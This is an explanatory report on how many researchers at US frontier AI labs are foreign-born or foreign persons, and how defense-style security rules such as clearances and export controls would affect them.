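# Foreign-born researchers at US frontier AI labs and the limits of defense-style security

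## What defense-style security asks of a lab's staff

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable US AI models. Many of the researchers who build these models come from abroad, and some are not US citizens. As the models have grown more powerful, some security experts have urged the labs to guard them the way defense contractors guard weapons designs. Defense-style security means the rules those contractors work under: security clearances (the government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level), controlled facilities, export controls, and access only for people whose work requires it. Several of these rules depend on citizenship, so they could exclude people an AI lab relies on.

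In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) compares the labs to private nuclear facilities and argues that regulation should increase with a model's danger. For the most dangerous models, Arnold recommends government-audited data centers and a classification system that treats models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Staff would need federal vetting, a security clearance and continuous security training. They would also be part of an insider-threat program, which targets people who might misuse legitimate access to steal, leak or sabotage. Arnold doesn't propose a limit on nationality, but the government generally grants clearances only to US citizens, so requiring clearances would in effect impose one.

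### What a lab has to protect, and from whom

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights from theft. It focused on weights because they combine the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief could also ignore every restriction the developer had put on the model's use.

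Training methods and a model's architecture, its structure before training begins, are harder to guard than its weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a lab can keep them behind software that lets employees use the model without copying it, and can watch for large transfers. An architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", as RAND put it, and many more employees need to know it. Partly for this reason, RAND left architecture and source code out of its study, so its ratings cover the security of weights but not of know-how. This matters a good deal for decisions about staff, because software cannot stop researchers from sharing what they remember.

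Labs also hold unreleased models. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed one that it had no plans to offer outside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Models now also produce discoveries that labs keep secret. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten the encryption that protects much of the world's data.

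Criminals and competitors would like some of this, but the labs' critics worry most about foreign governments. The labs have begun to act on that worry. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic had hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more. It also warned that states or competitors might pressure employees after they join.

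RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights. Five fall under human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. The other 33 range from exploiting software flaws to armed break-ins. Insiders can help with many of those too, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

### RAND's security levels and where the labs stand

RAND grades security by the attackers a system can probably stop. Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop the standard operations of the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 should stop most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being and thought reaching it would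 probably require help from the national security agencies.

The burden on employees rises with the security level. SL1 and SL2 require training, drills and monitoring software. SL3 adds an insider-threat program and cuts the number of people with access to the weights, and SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. At SL5, nobody enters the area where the weights are kept without supervision. RAND's overview of these measures includes no citizenship requirement. The closest it comes is at SL5, which calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information in its most restricted compartments, so a lab would have to deal with the clearance system. The experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels, especially about measures that would do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low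 tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

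That objection casts more doubt on the exact grade than on the broad finding, most of which Anthropic has conceded. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, its current class of protections, in May 2025, it described the security half as a defense of the weights against non-state attackers. In its August 2026 risk report, the company still says those protections can't handle sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown software exploits, and adds that no frontier developer meets that bar. A security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls on the weights, none of which depends on an employee's nationality. They include approval by two people before anyone gets access, limits on how fast data can leave the network, and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts.

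The labs are thus at least one level short of a defense against ordinary state espionage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry close this gap for the most capable models. It calls for security roughly at SL4 once AI can automate the work of large research teams, along with controls strong enough to restrain every insider, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. SL3 already covers disgruntled employees, so a lab that falls short of SL3 may have a problem with insiders of any nationality.

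### Four terms that the debate confuses

People arguing about "foreign researchers" often mix up four groups. Two of the terms below come from export law, which restricts the release of certain technology to foreigners even inside the United States. The people in the examples are invented.

- *Foreign-born* means born outside the United States, whatever the person's citizenship today. A researcher who grew up in Bangalore and became a US citizen in 2018 is foreign-born.
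- *Foreign national* means a person who is not a US citizen. A Canadian engineer with a green card (permanent residence) is a foreign national, however long she has lived in California. Some rules define the term more narrowly, so the text of each rule matters.
- *US person*, in export law, means a citizen, a green card holder, or someone whom the United States protects as a refugee or asylee. An Iranian scientist with asylum is a US person.
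- *Foreign person*, in export law, means anyone who is not a US person. A French researcher on a work visa is a foreign person.

The same individual can fall under several of these terms, and the outcome depends on which one a rule uses:

| Person | Foreign-born | Foreign national | Status in export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher from Bangalore, now a US citizen | Yes | No | US person |
| Canadian engineer with a green card | Yes | Yes | US person |
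| Iranian scientist with asylum | Yes | Yes | US person |
| French researcher on a work visa | Yes | Yes | Foreign person |

All four would count as foreign-born staff. Export law would restrict only the French researcher, while a clearance requirement would generally exclude everyone but the naturalized citizen. A count of researchers "from abroad" can therefore be several times the number a particular rule would affect.

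Officials' choice of words has practical consequences too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred "foreign nationals" from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ordinary meaning of that term includes the Canadian engineer and the Iranian scientist, even though export law normally treats them like citizens.

### The argument against defense rules for AI labs

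The case against putting the labs under defense rules has three premises:

1. The labs rely heavily on people from abroad.
2. Defense rules would exclude many of those people.
3. Their loss would cost more than the added protection is worth.

If all three are true, the United States should protect the labs without rules that sort people by citizenship. Security could still include guarded buildings, isolated networks and two-person approval for access to the weights.

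Testing the first premise requires a count of foreign-born staff at the labs themselves, since figures for the whole AI field include universities and thousands of ordinary companies. It also requires some measure of how much the labs depend on those staff. A lab may employ many people from abroad in jobs it could fill again within months, or a few in jobs that almost nobody else can do.

The second premise depends on researchers' citizenship and immigration status, not their birthplace, and on the wording of each rule and any waivers or licenses the government grants. It also depends on how many staff the rules cover. If only the small group that handles weights needed clearances, a lab might lose few people. If the lab had to classify its training methods, as Arnold proposes, it might have to clear most of its researchers. A common mistake is to prove the first premise with a figure for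 foreign-born staff and then reuse that figure for the second, even though it includes naturalized citizens, who count toward only the first.

The third premise is the hardest to support because it compares the harm from losing researchers with the theft the rule would prevent, and nobody has measured either well. The harm depends on how many researchers would leave, how many would never come, and what they would do elsewhere. A researcher who leaves for a foreign competitor takes the lab's methods along, so a rule meant to keep knowledge in the country could push some of it out. Any estimate of the theft prevented has to exclude theft by US citizens and remote hackers.

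### The argument for them

The opposing argument starts from the same facts about the workforce and takes them as a warning:

1. Foreign governments want what the labs hold, and have the means to go after it.
2. Hiring from all over the world gives those governments a way in.
3. Limits on citizenship would close off much of it.
4. A successful theft could do so much damage that preventing it justifies the loss of good researchers.

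The first of these is the best supported. Arnold cites the FBI's statement that it was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours, and the indictment of a Chinese national over an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google.

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, is 90 percent sure that Chinese spies are at work in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Malayalam-language report in Mathrubhumi, *There Are Chinese Spies in Both OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026, title translated). This is one person's estimate, and documented cases would carry more weight. Anthropic's disclosure about applicants with false identities is firmer evidence that someone is trying to get in. It also exposes a weakness in a citizenship rule, since an applicant who can invent an identity might also fake a US passport. Better identity checks would address this more directly.

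The third premise requires that foreign nationals pose a greater risk than citizens, by enough to justify a rule about the whole group. One plausible reason they might is that a government has more hold over someone whose parents still live within reach of its police. But extortion and bribery work on citizens too. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that, according to Rosen, the labs would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. A lab could do all of that by role, regardless of birthplace, although these measures could also slow the development of its models.

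The fourth premise does the most to make the argument persuasive, because it can hold even if theft is unlikely. Arnold fears that China could reach advanced artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) before the United States, by its own efforts or by espionage, and so gain a lasting monopoly on power. To avoid such a loss, even a small reduction in the chance of theft might be worth many resignations. But the same fear also supports the opposing argument, because a rule that drives researchers out of US labs reduces the US lead over China.

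The balance between the two arguments may also change as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 once its models have automated AI research, and one of its tests for that is whether they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. By then the weights would be worth more to a thief than they are today, and the lab would depend less on its researchers, including those from abroad. An estimate of how much citizenship limits would hurt a lab in 2026 may therefore overstate the harm they would do once it has the models that most need protection.

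## How many researchers at US labs come from abroad

No frontier lab publishes the nationality or birthplace of its staff. Even specialist work, such as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), uses figures for the AI field as a whole instead. Other estimates draw on lists of prominent researchers, conference papers, company announcements, founders' biographies and visa records. The broadest put the foreign share near two-thirds. But each estimate covers a different group of people, and almost none records citizenship, which the access rules depend on.

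### The 70 percent figure

The most quoted number comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found in 2023 that 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. CSET took AI papers published between 2010 and 2021 and ranked their US-affiliated authors by number of papers, citations and h-index. (A researcher with an h-index of 50 has 50 papers with at least 50 citations each.) The top 100 on each list, without duplicates, came to 217 people. CSET then searched their LinkedIn profiles, CVs and biographies for signs of a foreign background, and traced 50 of them to China, 14 to India, 10 to the United Kingdom and 9 to Taiwan.

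About 74 percent of these people held university posts while they were publishing the papers, and most did not work at anything like a frontier lab. By September 2022, 34 percent worked only in industry and another 14 percent combined industry with academia. Most were late in their careers or had retired. Rankings by output favor prolific authors (the top one averaged 75 papers a year), so they would miss a young engineer at a company that keeps its best work secret. The citation ranking included a much larger share of people in industry, with 61 of its 100 researchers working at companies.

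"Foreign-born or foreign-educated" is also a broad category. CSET included anyone who had attended high school or studied for any degree abroad, so an American with a master's from Oxford would count. It left out people whose background its analysts could not establish, which lowers the figure. CSET makes no claim about anyone's immigration status. Just Security gives the 70 percent figure "as of July 2023", but CSET's career data stop in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT.

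### Authors at the main AI conference

Several groups have used a larger sample, researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank inside the Paulson Institute in Chicago, started this work with the 2019 conference and repeated it for 2022. It recorded where each researcher in its sample earned a first degree and where they worked, and it treated the country of the first degree as the country of origin. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), people of American and Chinese origin made up 75 percent of the top researchers at US institutions in 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the Chinese share as 38 percent. That leaves 37 percent of American origin, so about 63 percent had gone to college outside the United States.

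Two newer studies use the December 2025 conference. The Economist drew a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Among the authors at American institutions, roughly 35 percent had a Chinese first degree and about as many had an American one, so around 65 percent did not have an American first degree.

The other study, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), covers more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors. Their career histories came from the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own details (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Carnegie's headline results are worldwide, but they also imply a figure for the United States. Of every 100 researchers in the study, 34 work in the United States. Thirteen took their first degree there, and 89 percent of those, or about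 12, stayed to work. Americans, defined by where they took their first degree, therefore hold about a third of the US posts, and people who went to college elsewhere hold the rest.

The two studies differ more on the Chinese share. Carnegie reports that the proportion of US-based researchers with Chinese first degrees rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Adding that to KrASIA's 38 percent would give 42 percent, well above The Economist's 35. Carnegie could include only authors with full career histories on the platform, which may explain some of the gap. The total share from abroad is nearly the same with either figure.

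All of these samples mix university staff with company staff, and they may capture people at frontier labs least well. The Economist points out that scientists in China often need conference papers to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in labs that publish little. Google was the top institution in MacroPolo's ranking for 2022, and Peking University was the top institution in Carnegie's for 2025. The change may be partly because US companies have become less willing to publish.

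### Why a first degree is a poor guide to citizenship

In an earlier study, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the country of a researcher's first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". This measure misses people who moved to the United States as children or came for college, and it wrongly counts Americans who went to college abroad as foreign. It also doesn't show who has since become a US citizen.

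The Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest AI* (2024) reported that 42 percent of top researchers were "foreign nationals" working in a different country. The tracker run by MacroPolo, the institute's think tank, had data on where they went to college but not on their citizenship, so the 42 percent would include a researcher from Bangalore who had become a US citizen.

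The economists Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, tested how well the location of a person's first degree identifies immigrants. They emailed graduates of leading US doctoral programs in AI, asked where they were from, and compared the answers with where they had earned their first degrees. This proxy correctly classified 81 percent of the immigrants and 98 percent of the natives. Nearly one immigrant in five had gone to college in the United States and was misclassified as a native. Only 14 percent of the graduates replied, or about 220 people, so the error rates are approximate, but they suggest that studies using this proxy undercount the foreign-born. Such studies could still overcount foreign nationals, because they include immigrants who have become US citizens.

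### The newer figures attributed to MacroPolo

Some recent articles credit MacroPolo with a later set of numbers. Just Security, for instance, reports that 38 percent of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences went to college in China, and that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work in the United States. Both figures appear in *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a page on MacroPolo's archive site that is labeled Version 3.0 and gives its sample size as 4,622 researchers.

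There are good reasons to doubt that MacroPolo produced them. MacroPolo announced on the same site that it was closing and that no new work would appear there. Carnegie dates the closure to 2025, yet the page purportedly includes data from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, held that December. Carnegie also presents its own study as the third edition of the tracker.

The site is also inconsistent. Its home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, puts the share of top researchers trained in China at 47 percent, which was MacroPolo's real figure for 2022, while the tracker page puts it at 38 percent. One article on the site, *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, carries the names of three researchers and is dated June 2020, but it cites papers from the 2024 conference. The tracker page also puts the share of top China-educated researchers who work in China at only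 11 percent, whereas Carnegie found 57 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025.

The 38 percent figure may be a garbled version of a real result, since KrASIA reports the same number as the share of top researchers *at US organizations* in 2022 who had graduated from Chinese universities. The 72 percent figure has no comparable source. The whole set is best left out of any estimate.

### Doctoral graduates and the companies that hire them

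Fry and Glennon's main data are more relevant to the labs because they follow people into particular jobs. They cover 1,757 people who finished AI doctorates at 20 leading US universities between 2014 and 2018. Just over half had earned their first degree abroad. Of the whole sample, 20 percent came from China and 8 percent from India.

The immigrants were more likely than the natives to take a first job at a top AI employer. Of the 522 graduates from low- and middle-income Asian countries, nearly all of them from China or India, 51 percent did so, compared with 38 percent of the 396 other immigrants and 26 percent of the 839 natives. Multiplying each rate by the size of its group gives about 635 hires. About 417 of them, or 66 percent, were immigrants, although immigrants were only 52 percent of the graduates.

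Google, Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft and Amazon hired especially heavily from abroad, and immigrants made up at least half of the hires at each. Graduates from the low- and middle-income Asian countries made up 38 to 55 percent of hires at these companies, and other immigrants made up 12 to 26 percent.

These graduates entered the job market before ChatGPT existed. Fry and Glennon's list of top AI employers includes Disney and Wells Fargo but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The data also leave out anyone without a US doctorate, such as a researcher recruited directly from Paris or an engineer who went to work after a bachelor's degree. Labs employ both kinds of people, and their absence could bias the result in either direction.

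### Counts inside OpenAI and Meta

For OpenAI, the best evidence is a list of contributors to GPT-5, the model it released in August 2025. The Economist found that 15 percent of the 483 contributors it looked up had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. This is less than half the 35 percent it found among conference authors at American institutions, even though that figure counted only first degrees. The list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers may be higher. The 15 percent figure also doesn't measure how many contributors came from other countries, such as India, Poland or Canada.

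Counting the universities that feed a lab may understate how many of its researchers come from abroad, because many foreign researchers reach the labs through a US doctorate. *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) reports that the ten universities that supply most of OpenAI's model developers are all American, led by Stanford and the University of California. Fry and Glennon give the example of Ji Lin, who later joined Nvidia and then OpenAI, where he contributed to GPT-4. He went to college in China before taking a doctorate at MIT, but a count of feeder universities could record him only as an MIT graduate.

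Meta is the only lab with a published count of immigrants among named researchers. When Mark Zuckerberg announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, New York Times, 2025). A leaked list mentioned by The Economist described half of the lab's researchers as being from China.

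Eleven people are a tiny sample, and Zuckerberg chose them because other companies wanted them too. If two-thirds of the candidates had been foreign-born, a random pick of 11 would have been all immigrants only about 1 percent of the time. The foreign-born share may be higher among the most sought-after researchers, or Meta's recruiters may have drawn on a particular circle of colleagues. The announcement doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't list citizenship, and some of the 11 may well have green cards or US passports after years of work in the country.

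Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for Google DeepMind or xAI. Google DeepMind would be hard to count because its headquarters are in London. A British researcher who has always worked there was born outside the United States, but is not an immigrant and does not work at a US site. Whether to include such people depends on whether a rule would apply only to the company's US offices or to everyone with access to its models.

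### Founders

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 25 of the 42 US companies on the 2025 Forbes "AI 50" list of promising AI startups, or 60 percent, had at least one immigrant founder (*Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants*, 2025). Nine immigrant founders came from India, eight from China and three from France. Earlier counts using the same list put the share of companies with an immigrant founder at 66 percent in 2019 and 65 percent in 2023.

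The institute's figure is the share of companies with at least one immigrant founder, so it can be higher than the share of founders who are immigrants. If every startup had four founders and each had a one-in-five chance of being an immigrant, about 59 percent of startups would have at least one immigrant founder. The institute's result is therefore compatible with 80 percent of founders being American-born.

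OpenAI is on the list because of Elon Musk (born in South Africa), Ilya Sutskever (born in the Soviet Union) and Wojciech Zaremba (born in Poland). Musk and Sutskever have left the company. Anthropic is on the list because of Jack Clark, born in the United Kingdom. The count is decent evidence that immigrants helped start the US industry, but it doesn't measure who works in the labs now. It also leaves out Google and Meta, which are too old and too large for a list of startups.

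### Visa records

Government visa data are useful because they cover people who were not citizens or permanent residents when they received the visa. The H-1B is a temporary visa for foreign workers in specialized jobs. Anthropic had 219 approved H-1B beneficiaries between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to US immigration data reported in Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (2026). Metz and Tan report that Meta received approvals for around 6,300 H-1B visas in 2025 alone, second only to Amazon. Meta's total covers the entire company, so its AI researchers can't be counted separately.

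Many foreign employees never need an H-1B, so the 219 is not the total number of foreigners at Anthropic. Some arrive with green cards. Others hold an O-1A, a visa for people of extraordinary ability, which IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) lists among the visas that foreign AI researchers use. Fry and Glennon explain that recent graduates can work on their student visas for up to three years if their degree is in science or engineering. They also describe the H-1B as uncertain for companies, because the government caps new visas at 85,000 a year and allocates them by lottery, which selected about 42 percent of entries in fiscal year 2022. That uncertainty gives labs a strong reason to try other routes for researchers they badly want.

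The figure of 219 can also be too high. It counts approvals over six fiscal years, so it may include people who have since left Anthropic or become permanent residents, and it isn't limited to research jobs. It is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum for the number of foreign persons on the research staff.

The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), by President Biden's economists, gives a rare figure based on citizenship. It found that nearly half of the graduates of AI-relevant doctoral programs were not US citizens, though some had green cards and were therefore US persons.

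### A range for foreign-born researchers

Five of the counts measure roughly the same thing, the share of AI researchers in the United States who came from somewhere else:

| Source | People counted | Date | Test of origin | Share from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Most published and cited US-based researchers | Papers from 2010 to 2021 | Birth, high school or any degree abroad | 70% |
| MacroPolo, with KrASIA | Conference authors at US institutions | 2022 | First degree | About 63% |
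| The Economist | Conference authors at US institutions | 2025 | First degree | About 65% |
| Carnegie Endowment | Conference authors working in the United States | 2025 | First degree | About 66% |
| Fry and Glennon | US doctoral graduates hired by top AI employers | Graduates of 2014 to 2018 | First degree | About 66% |

The agreement among the five sources is weaker evidence than it appears, because three rely on the same conference and none samples a frontier lab. Any range for the labs has to allow for how their staff might differ from the people sampled.

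The low estimate, 50 percent, is based on OpenAI. Among The Economist's conference authors at American institutions, about 35 percent were educated in China, 35 percent in America and 30 percent elsewhere. If only 15 percent of a lab's staff were from China, as the GPT-5 list suggests, and the rest were split between Americans and people from elsewhere in the same 35 to 30 ratio, people from elsewhere would make up 39 percent of the staff. The total from abroad would then be 54 percent. Rounding down to 50 percent allows for some engineers hired straight from American colleges.

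The high estimate corrects the first-degree figures for immigrants who went to college in the United States. If *t* is the true share of immigrants, Fry and Glennon's error rates imply that the share measured from first degrees will be 0.81 × *t* + 0.02 × (1 − *t*). A measured share of 65 percent corresponds to a true share of about 80 percent. Because the correction depends on a small survey, 80 percent is better taken as an upper limit than as a best guess.

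A defensible estimate is therefore that **50 to 80 percent of the researchers at US frontier labs are foreign-born**. Two-thirds is a reasonable single guess, and applying the same correction to the low figure of 54 percent also gives about 66 percent. The range covers only research staff, and the share across a whole company, including sales and legal staff, could be quite different.

### A wider range for foreign persons

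Estimating the share of foreign persons also requires knowing what proportion of foreign-born researchers are not yet US persons, which no lab has published. That proportion probably depends a good deal on the age of the staff, because a researcher who finished a doctorate two years ago may still be working on a student visa, while one who arrived in 2005 has had two decades to get a green card.

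A lab made up entirely of recent graduates would be near the top of the range. The White House figure implies that slightly under half of new AI doctorates go to non-citizens. In Fry and Glennon's data, about 45 percent of all immigrants joined a top AI employer, compared with 26 percent of natives. If non-citizens join at the immigrants' rate and citizens at the natives' rate, non-citizens would make up about 62 percent of new hires. Some already have green cards, so the share of foreign persons would be 60 percent or less.

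The share of foreign persons would be lowest at a lab with an older, settled staff. CSET cites a finding that about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top US doctoral programs in AI planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship once eligible. If half of a lab's researchers were foreign-born and everyone with such plans had succeeded, 13 percent of the research staff would still be foreign persons. The share could be slightly lower, since some of those without such plans may have applied later.

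That puts the share of **foreign persons at roughly 10 to 60 percent**. In a lab with 1,000 researchers, between 500 and 800 would be foreign-born, but a rule aimed at foreign persons might affect only 100 to 600 of them. A rule aimed at all foreign nationals would affect more.

The labs could narrow these ranges quickly because they already have nearly all the data they would need to publish a count. US employers must verify that every new employee may work in the country, and employees state on the standard form whether they are citizens, permanent residents or other foreigners with permission to work.

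## Who can hold a security clearance

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance. Naturalized citizens qualify on the same terms as citizens by birth, although having close relatives abroad can delay an application or lead to its denial. These rules apply only to access to classified information, and most work at the frontier labs is unclassified.

eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) is the main regulation for companies that handle classified government information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the clearance process for companies that work with the Pentagon. Suppose a lab wins a contract to train a model on data classified as Secret and wants to assign two researchers, Wei and Julien, to it. Wei grew up in Chengdu, became a US citizen in 2022 and has parents in China. Julien is a French citizen on a work visa.

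### From the company's clearance to the employee's

The lab needs a facility clearance before any employee may see classified information, and it cannot apply for one itself. The manual's section on companies, eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor the lab for work that requires classified access. The government also checks for foreign ownership or control. The lab's senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat program all need clearances, so non-citizens cannot fill those posts. DCSA aims to finish vetting 90 percent of companies within 14 days of receiving their paperwork.

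Next, the lab must decide that Wei's access is essential to the contract. It can't clear its whole research staff in case a contract comes along, because the manual limits clearance requests to the minimum number of people and forbids "a cache of cleared employees". The lab may request a clearance for a new recruit before her first day only if she has accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of approval.

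Wei then proves her citizenship with an original document, such as a US passport or naturalization certificate. Julien can't, so the ordinary process ends here for him.

Wei gives her fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, which covers her relatives, foreign contacts, finances and past conduct. The lab's security officer checks that the form is complete and may not use her answers for anything else inside the company. Investigators run automated record checks and hold interviews when something needs explaining. A Top Secret clearance requires a more thorough investigation than a Secret one, and some agencies add a polygraph test.

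Government adjudicators, not the lab, decide whether Wei is eligible. If they approve her, she signs a nondisclosure agreement and can see only the classified information her work requires. She may get temporary eligibility while she waits, but only if nothing adverse has turned up. Temporary eligibility is limited to US citizens and normally lasts no more than a year.

After approval, checks continue through continuous vetting, in which automated systems search records for new problems. This has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations, which DCSA stopped offering at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026) reports that contractors' employees now update their questionnaires every five years instead. About 984,000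 enrollments in DCSA's system come from industry, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. An unresolved alert can delay an employee's move to another contract, even if the alert turns out to be harmless.

### The exception for non-citizens

Julien's one other route is a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which lets a non-citizen see specified classified information without a clearance. The lab would have to show that he has unique or unusual skills that this contract urgently needs, and that no citizen who has a clearance, or could get one, is readily available. If Wei can do the same work, the request would probably fail. A senior official at the contracting agency would also have to approve it.

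An LAA goes no higher than Secret. Under eCFR, it also excludes several kinds of information at any level:

- nuclear weapons data
- communications security, such as the codes that protect government messages
- intelligence
- classified material supplied by another government
- NATO information, unless the holder is from a NATO country and meets extra conditions
- anything that US officials have not approved for release to the holder's own country

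The last exclusion may be manageable for a French citizen, but it probably rules out nearly everything for a Chinese citizen. The ban on access to intelligence would also keep Julien off much of the work a lab might do for the spy agencies, however friendly his country is.

DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* ties each LAA to one program or project, and the agency cancels it when the work ends. Julien would need a new LAA for the lab's next classified contract.

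The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency doesn't seem to publish how many Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) it grants. The federal industrial security manual reserves them for "rare circumstances" and requires contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may involve classified information. Under those conditions, a lab might use an LAA for one irreplaceable specialist, but it could not keep a few hundred foreign researchers on a classified project.

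The citizenship requirement comes from Executive Order 12968, as ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains. A president could therefore amend it without Congress, but proposals to secure the labs should not rely on that happening.

### How adjudicators weigh family abroad

Adjudicators apply the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4. Its 13 headings include allegiance, debt, alcohol and the use of computers. Adjudicators are supposed to weigh the whole person and may not discriminate by national origin, so Wei's childhood in Chengdu doesn't count against her by itself. But they must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. RAND's guide for applicants correctly describes no single issue as automatically disqualifying, but under SEAD-4 one issue can still be enough for a denial.

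Wei's main difficulty is Guideline B, on foreign influence. It covers relatives, friends, property and business abroad that create a "heightened risk" of pressure, manipulation or divided loyalty. Adjudicators also consider the country, including whether it is known to target Americans for secrets. Wei can address the concern by showing that her parents' position makes it unlikely she would ever have to choose between them and the United States, or that her ties to America are so deep that she would choose the United States anyway. It also helps if contact is casual and infrequent, but contact with parents rarely is.

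Guideline C, on foreign preference, concerns a person's actions. Holding dual citizenship, voting in a foreign election or renewing a foreign passport can be disqualifying only if it conflicts with US interests or the person tried to hide it. Taking a job with a foreign government or failing to use a US passport when entering or leaving the country could also be a problem. If Wei exercised her rights as a Chinese citizen before she became an American, the timing counts in her favor.

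Two recent decisions show how demanding Guideline B can be. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00963* (2026), an administrative judge considered a 43-year-old engineer from Russia who had moved to the United States in 2016 and become a citizen in 2022. He owned a home, belonged to a church and had four children in the United States, and he had not been back to Russia. A manager at his company vouched for him, and the judge accepted that the character evidence supported approval.

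But his mother, six siblings and parents-in-law still lived in Russia. He spoke to his mother one to three times a month and had given her about $5,000 over the years. His wife co-owned an apartment there with her father, and her share was worth about $52,000. The judge denied the clearance in April 2026 on foreign influence alone, 23 months after the engineer applied.

The applicant in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00962* (2026) was a 58-year-old engineer with US, Israeli and Russian citizenship. He had served in the Israeli army reserve and renewed his Israeli passport after becoming an American. The judge found that he had answered the concerns about foreign preference, but not those about his relatives in Israel and his wife's parents in Russia. The government's lawyer argued that even a friendly country can present a heightened risk, and quoted an earlier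 ruling that heightened risk "is not a high standard to meet". The judge denied this clearance too, 25 months after he applied.

Neither man had family in China, and two denials aren't enough to estimate a failure rate. The hearings office handles contested cases, and it grants some clearances. Still, Wei's position closely resembles the first engineer's. The April decision includes government background material that names China, Russia and Iran as the most pressing foreign threats to US critical infrastructure and describes Chinese efforts to steal technology from American manufacturers and research institutions. Wei would have to overcome much the same presumption about her parents' country, and an AI lab is an obvious target for that kind of theft.

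### How long a clearance takes

A contractor's employee now waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a first Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs. A Top Secret case takes 20 days to start, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret case takes 21, 59 and 117 days for the same stages.

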